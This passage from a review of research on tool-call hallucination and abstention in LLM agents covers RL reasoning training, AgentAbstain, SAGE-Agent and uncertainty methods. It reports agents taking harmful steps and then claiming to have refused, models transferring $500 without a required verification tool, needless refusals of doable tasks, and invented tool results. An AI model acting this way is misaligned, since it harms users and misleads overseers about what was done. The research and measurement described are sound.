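DeepSeek-R1, another language model, judges the responses. It counts direct answers as hallucinations, along with calls to unsuitable or nonexistent tools. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B writes that it has used a restaurant tool and found the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", but the response contains no call that software could run. The published rates therefore combine inappropriate calls with made-up answers, whereas When2Call counts the two separately.

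In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tools. The model reasons, calls tools and receives a reward based only on the outcome. The next table shows its hallucination rates and its reward on held-out SynTool tasks, along with results for a control and two attempted remedies.

| Version | No tool listed | Unsuitable tool | Reward |
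|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model trained with reasoning earned twice its original reward but did not respond correctly to a single request with an unsuitable tool.

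### Is the reasoning itself to blame?

Practice with tools can't be the whole cause of the rise in hallucination, which happened in both settings again when Yin and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no tools. They ran this experiment because every SynTool task needs a tool, so the model might have learned always to use one.

The version trained without written reasoning, on the same data and reward, tests whether reinforcement learning in general is responsible. Its hallucination rates rose by only 7 points with no tool listed and 9 with an unsuitable tool. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters most. However, this version also learned much less, since its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the reasoning version. For each 0.01 of reward gained, hallucination with an unsuitable tool rose by about 1.5 points without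 reasoning and 2.0 with it. With no tool listed, the figures were 1.1 and 2.4. Reasoning may well add to the problem, but part of the gap could arise because the reasoning model changed more during training. Comparing versions of the two models that earn the same reward would help check this.

A general decline in the model's ability to follow instructions is a less likely explanation, because scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points after training with reasoning. Accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks also rose from 13.6 to 23.5 percent.

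Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models with and without enhanced reasoning, including models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In all eight pairs, the reasoning version had the higher rate in both settings. Most of the pairs are separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. Qwen3 provides the best-controlled comparison because the same model can think or answer directly. With an unsuitable tool, thinking raised the rate from 36.2 to 56.8 percent in Qwen3-8B, but only from 46.6 to 50.7 percent in Qwen3-32B, a difference of 12 responses in 296.

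Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes the effect to the training reward. On GSM8K, a wrong number and "I don't know" both get no reward, but a guess is sometimes right. Training therefore favours guessing over abstaining, and the habit carries over to requests that need a missing tool. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average across two pairs of models. AbstentionBench supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the result with tools.

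If the reward is the cause, developers should be able to keep the reasoning and reward the model for declining when no tool fits. But both versions had the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain why the version trained without reasoning changed so little.

### What the remedies cost

Warning the model in the prompt not to use any tools not provided there made almost no difference. Yin and colleagues also tried preference training, using pairs that favoured an honest admission when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. This removed just over 60 percent of the increase in hallucination in both settings, but also nearly half of the gain in reward.

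The model's reward was still well above the original 0.22, so it had not simply returned to where it started. But its hallucination rates also remained higher than before the reasoning training. The drop in reward may mean that the model had become reluctant to call, despite the pairs meant to prevent this. The rate at which it missed necessary calls would settle the question, but Yin and colleagues don't report it.

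They tested two remedies on one model, which can't establish their conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". In the When2Call study, the 8B model learned to decline far more often without losing accuracy on BFCL's answerable requests, and Llama improved on APIBench after Relign. But neither model had first gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a heavily trained reasoning model may still be harder to correct.

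### When thinking reduces calls

In other experiments, thinking also made inappropriate calls rarer, as it did on SABEval. Ke and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on, using three styles of system prompt and offering either no tools or one unsuitable tool. They counted only calls that the model wrote after its reasoning. The figures are percentages with thinking off and on.

| System prompt | Inappropriate calls | Necessary calls missed |
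|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 → 1.9 | 2.8 → 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 → 0.7 | 17.3 → 19.1 |
| Directive | 26.0 → 0.4 | 13.8 → 20.2 |

Ke and colleagues describe this as a bias towards abstention, because the model also misses more necessary calls. But with the neutral prompt, thinking also makes the model much better at distinguishing the two situations, raising Youden's index from 0.53 to 0.80. With the guarded prompt, the index rises less, from 0.63 to 0.82, and the model misses over five times as many necessary calls as it does without thinking.

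The different ways of counting could explain much of the conflict with *The Reasoning Trap*. A model that thinks may stop writing calls but still invent an answer, which Yin and colleagues count as a hallucination and Ke and colleagues do not. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation, since thinking lowered its call rate on SABEval but raised its hallucination rate on SimpleToolHalluBench. The prompts may also contribute. In tests with an unsuitable tool, Yin and colleagues told reasoning models to think first and then call functions if needed, which could encourage a call. They could check these explanations by sorting their existing responses into calls and direct answers.

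Evidence from longer tasks is more limited. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the reasoning version of a model never invented a tool name, while the version without reasoning did so 97 times, but all in two tasks.

Thinking can also lead a model to skip a tool that it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that correctly used its code tool with thinking off, but with thinking on did the calculation in its reasoning and confidently gave the wrong answer.

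## How agents abstain or ask for clarification in multi-step tasks

Suppose the shop turns its assistant into an agent, a model that works in several steps and gets the result of each call before choosing the next. A customer asks it to cancel order 4182 and reorder the same shoes in a larger size. The agent cancels the order, then finds that no tool can place a new one. The cancellation call was well formed and the customer had asked for it, but the customer now has no shoes on order. The agent should have checked that its tools could finish the task before taking a step it couldn't undo.

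*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well agents recognise when not to act. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### A task and its impossible twin

The AgentAbstain benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, while the other has a single change to the request, the stored data or the tools that gives the agent a reason to stop. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no complete pair right, and one that chooses between acting and refusing at random scores at most 25 percent.

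The tasks run in 42 simulated environments, such as a file system or a flight-booking service. They cover eight reasons to stop.

| Reason to stop | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Find the boarding pass email for booking", with no booking code | 39 |
| Ambiguous action | "Finalize" a draft email, which could mean save it or send it | 30 |
| Conflicting constraints | A nonstop flight with at least one stop | 32 |
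| High stakes | Delete every file in the documents folder | 31 |
| Missing tool | The task requires an eligibility check, but no tool can do one | 34 |
| Failing tool | The only search tool returns an error every time | 34 |
| Conflicting evidence | A GPS log gives inconsistent locations for the same period | 30 |
| Risk found midway | The records carry a tag that forbids sharing them | 33 |

An agent can spot the first five from the request and the list of tools, but it discovers the last three only when it calls a tool.

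Two of the eight reasons, a missing tool and a failing tool, leave the agent without a tool for the job. The missing-tool tasks are similar to BFCL's irrelevance cases, and some are based on them, but the remaining tools can often do part of the work, so an agent may start a task it can't finish. In the failing-tool tasks, the tool is listed and looks usable. These tasks also exclude cases with a safe workaround, because the agent should use one if it exists. For example, if an agent can't forward an email but can read it and send the text in a new one, it should do that.

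### Stopping without saying so

AgentAbstain is stricter than BFCL because the agent must avoid the calls that would carry out the task and also tell the user about the problem or ask about it. The agent may still do the safe parts of a task. A program checks for the calls it should have avoided, and GPT-5.4 judges its final reply. For the 132 pairs that ask only for information, the result depends only on the reply.

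Agents abstained correctly in 59.9 percent of the runs where they should have. In another 17.8 percent, they avoided the harmful step but didn't say so, and in 19.7 percent they took it without objecting. The remaining 2.6 percent are the most misleading, because the agents took the harmful step and then wrote as if they had refused.

The strict rule, which doesn't count silent stops as abstention, greatly lowers some scores. Counting them would raise the share of pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets right from 59 to 75 percent, and Kimi K2.5's share from 34 to 58 percent. A silent stop does no damage, but it would leave the shop's customer waiting for shoes that nobody had ordered.

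### The strongest models

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on every task. The newest models were those available in May 2026. The table gives results in percent for the four models with the highest pair scores and two weaker ones for comparison.

| Model | Doable task right | Correct abstention | Both right | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 6 |
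| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 15 |

Most of the last column follows from two other published figures. Let H be the share of tasks on which an agent rightly abstains, according to the judge, and F the share on which it does so needlessly. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve, the two figures are

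d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

so z(F) = −c − d′/2. A higher d′ means that the agent separates the two kinds of task better, and a higher c that it leans towards acting. For Opus 4.7, d′ is 1.73 and c is 0.01, which gives an F of 19 percent.

The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, get almost the same share of pairs right. They also tell the two kinds of task apart about equally well, with a Youden's index (H − F) of about 0.62 for Gemini and 0.61 for Opus. But Opus refuses doable tasks three times as often as Gemini. A shop whose agent can issue refunds might prefer Opus, while one whose agent only looks things up would probably prefer Gemini.

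Liu and colleagues emphasise that no model gets 60 percent of pairs right, but this result depends on the judge and the agent software. With GLM-5 as the judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 64 percent, and so does Opus 4.7 when it runs in different agent software. In that software, Opus abstains correctly on 92 percent of tasks instead of 79 percent, but gets fewer of the doable ones right. Developers should therefore test the model and the software together.

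### A missing tool and a broken one

Missing tools are the easiest of the eight reasons to abstain, with an average pair score of 67 percent, compared with 28 percent for conflicting evidence. Agents also score above average when tools fail. But a model may handle one of these situations well and the other badly. The next table shows how often the agent abstained correctly among pairs in which it got the doable task right.

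| Model | Tool missing | Tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 31 |
| Average of all 17 models | 78 | 76 |

All seven OpenAI models in the test did better when a tool failed than when it was missing, while nine of the other ten models did better when it was missing. With only 34 pairs per reason, individual figures are rough, and even a model with a perfect score could have a true failure rate of about 10 percent. But such a consistent split between developers is unlikely to be due to chance.

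Skipped steps may explain part of it. An agent that never calls the broken tool doesn't see the error and can report a result it hasn't checked. Across the three reasons that emerge midway through a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 14 percent of its runs without encountering the problem, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1 percent for Opus 4.7.

The opposite weakness is acting when a needed tool is missing, which can be expensive. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 identified that the tool for verifying a payment was missing but transferred $500 anyway.

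### Carrying on after the warning

In 74 percent of the failures on problems that emerge midway, the warning had already appeared in a tool result and the agent carried on. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly because they don't act on problems they have noticed. However, the logs show only that the model received the warning, not that it understood it.

AgentAbstain grades actions and final replies, not stated confidence, so its scores can't show whether these agents had doubts. Asking agents for a confidence score before each consequential call would help distinguish those that had doubts from those that didn't.

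Adding a sentence or two to the system prompt helps models that act too readily. Liu and colleagues told agents to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable with their tools, and to refuse or ask for clarification if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash then got 63 percent of pairs right, up from 40 percent, although its needless refusals doubled to 11.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 37 to 58 percent. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, became too cautious. The researchers wrote the instruction with their eight categories in mind, so it may help less with problems they didn't anticipate.

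*Agentic Abstention*, a concurrent benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang, also measures how quickly an agent stops. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks become impossible. The request may be vague or rest on a false premise, or the environment may lack a product or a prerequisite, so the obstacle is usually not a failing tool. Speed matters because an agent that searches fifty pages for a product that doesn't exist wastes time and money even if it eventually gives up. AgentAbstain mainly measures whether the agent stopped before doing harm. Agents that succeeded on it made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more calls after the problem appeared.

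### Asking the question that is worth most

AgentAbstain counts both refusals and clarifying questions as abstention. The agent still has to choose between them, and a question helps only if some answer would make the task possible.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, treat asking as a decision with benefits and drawbacks. Their SAGE-Agent first has a language model propose candidate calls and mark any unknown arguments. An argument's certainty is 1 if it has a value, 1/k if it could take any of k values, and 0.0001 if the possibilities are unlimited. The agent multiplies the certainties of a call's arguments to get the certainty of the call, then rescales the candidates' certainties to add up to 1.

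Suppose a customer with four open orders writes "Cancel my order", and the agent proposes four equally likely cancellations at 0.25 each. A question is worth the expected gain in the certainty of the best call:

value = Σ (best candidate for each possible answer) − best candidate now

The question "Which order?" has four possible answers, each of which leaves one candidate call. Its value is 4 · 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75. The agent subtracts 0.5 for each time it has already asked about the same argument. It then asks the question if the result is at least 0.025, a tenth of the best candidate's certainty.

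By the same rule, the agent won't ask a third question if the customer's first two answers are unhelpful, because that question would score 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25. Since the agent can only ask or execute, it would then execute its best candidate, canceling one of the four orders at random.

The method also has no safeguard against a tool that doesn't fit the request, because its certainty formula measures only whether a call is complete. If the customer asks when order 4182 will arrive and the model proposes `cancel_order(id=4182)`, every argument has a value, so the certainty is 1 and the agent makes the call at once. The agent avoids this error only if the language model doesn't propose the call.

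Suri and colleagues tested the agent on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, where a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. Some requests are complete, some lack details, and some are "infeasible", meaning they would cause an error if carried out as written, for example because of an invalid argument. The table compares the agent with an ordinary agent whose prompt describes the tools' parameters in detail, using GPT-4o as the underlying model. "Coverage" is the percentage of tool calls that match the correct ones.

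| Requests | Coverage, ordinary agent | Coverage, SAGE-Agent | Questions, ordinary agent | Questions, SAGE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1 | 71.7 | 2.10 | 1.08 |
| Ambiguous | 55.7 | 59.7 | 2.56 | 1.39 |
| Infeasible | 61.5 | 67.3 | 2.03 | 1.26 |

SAGE-Agent makes more correct calls while asking about half as many questions. But it asks almost as often when nothing is missing as when something is, and much of the reduction therefore comes from asking less overall rather than from asking more selectively.

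The infeasible requests don't test whether an agent will decline, because their correct outcome is still a set of tool calls, which the agent can reach once the user corrects the request. They show that asking questions can fix a request with a bad argument, but none of them lacks a suitable tool. The researchers also used the certainty measure as a training reward on When2Call, where refusing is an option, but the reward gives every refusal the same certainty of 1.

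### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent may have low confidence because the user was vague or because the task is hard, and it should ask a question only in the first case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent write two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence is how confident the agent is that its next action will bring it closer to the goal. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

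This method needs no token probabilities or extra samples. Matsnev tested it on five models, including GPT-5.1, in an online shop and a simulated household. About half the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt. When an agent asked about one of these, it received the full request and carried on. The table gives averages over the five models. F1 penalises both missed vague requests and unjustified questions, and accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The last row is calculated for an agent that always asks.

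| Method | Shop, F1 | Shop, accuracy | Household, F1 | Household, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate number works clearly better than a single one, but the F1 scores overstate how well it works. In the household tasks, its F1 is about the same as for an agent that always asks, and only its accuracy shows that it has learned to tell vague requests from clear ones. In the shopping tasks, its decisions are no better than chance. When GPT-5.1 asked a question there, the request was vague only 27 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a detailed request is harder to match with a product, while almost any shirt satisfies a vague request for one.

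The extra self-assessment may also distract the agent. Average success across all five sets of tasks fell from 28.6 percent when the agent gave one score and did not retain it to 27.0 percent when it gave two and retained both. Matsnev found that agents that failed often wrote at length about whether the request was clear, then reasoned little about the action.

Every vague request in these tests becomes feasible once the user answers a clarifying question, so the tests don't show what happens when no answer could help. For example, "When will order 4182 arrive?" is clear, so its request uncertainty should be 0 even if the agent has no tool for tracking orders. The missing tool could only show up as low action confidence, but the method has no rule for using that number. A developer could add a rule that makes the agent decline when the request is clear but no action seems promising.

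Such a rule would depend on agents reporting low confidence in actions that are unlikely to succeed. In Matsnev's tests, agents were overconfident with every method. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

### Why the scores of single calls do not add up

It might seem natural to score every call in a task and add up the results. For one kind of score this would be correct:

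−ln P(all steps right) = Σ −ln P(step t right | earlier steps right)

But G-NLL and similar scores use the probability that the model writes a call, which can differ greatly from the probability that the call is correct once the agent has made a mistake. An agent that has picked the wrong order may write every later call about that order with near certainty, so each call adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty score.

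Multiplying step probabilities also gives longer tasks lower scores, just as multiplying token probabilities does for longer calls. Suppose a flawless task takes 12 steps, each with a probability of 0.95. The product is 0.54. A three-step task with a disastrous cancellation at 0.80 and two lookups at 0.99 looks safer because its product is 0.78. Averaging the probabilities removes the length effect, but one doubtful cancellation barely lowers the average when the task also includes a long series of harmless lookups.

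Matsnev shows how misleading the length effect can be. In the household tasks, the product of the agent's confidence values over all steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing every confidence value with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed tasks took more steps, and the product mostly measured that. Matsnev's formula takes the T-th root of a product over T steps, which should remove most of this effect. Random numbers would be unlikely to score so well under that formula, so the figures probably come from the plain product.

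No other way of combining the scores works everywhere. The product did best in the household, the average on a set of simulated websites, and the average or the last step's confidence in the shop. G-NLL's results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks also vary widely, which is consistent with this.

Some methods try to model how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. According to Matsnev, SAUP weights each step according to the situation and improves AUROC by up to 20 percent over using the last step alone. UProp uses repeated runs to estimate how strongly the steps depend on one another. Both need resources that many developers lack, such as token probabilities, repeated runs or labelled examples.

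A total also gives every step equal weight, although a failed lookup takes only a moment and may even help the agent discover that a tool is broken, while a cancellation can't be undone. According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint that blocks a call if the request is underspecified, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority, and then asks the user, verifies the fact or hands the task over. For the customer who wants larger shoes, the check would have to happen before the cancellation and also cover the next step, because `cancel_order` is the right tool for the first half of the request.
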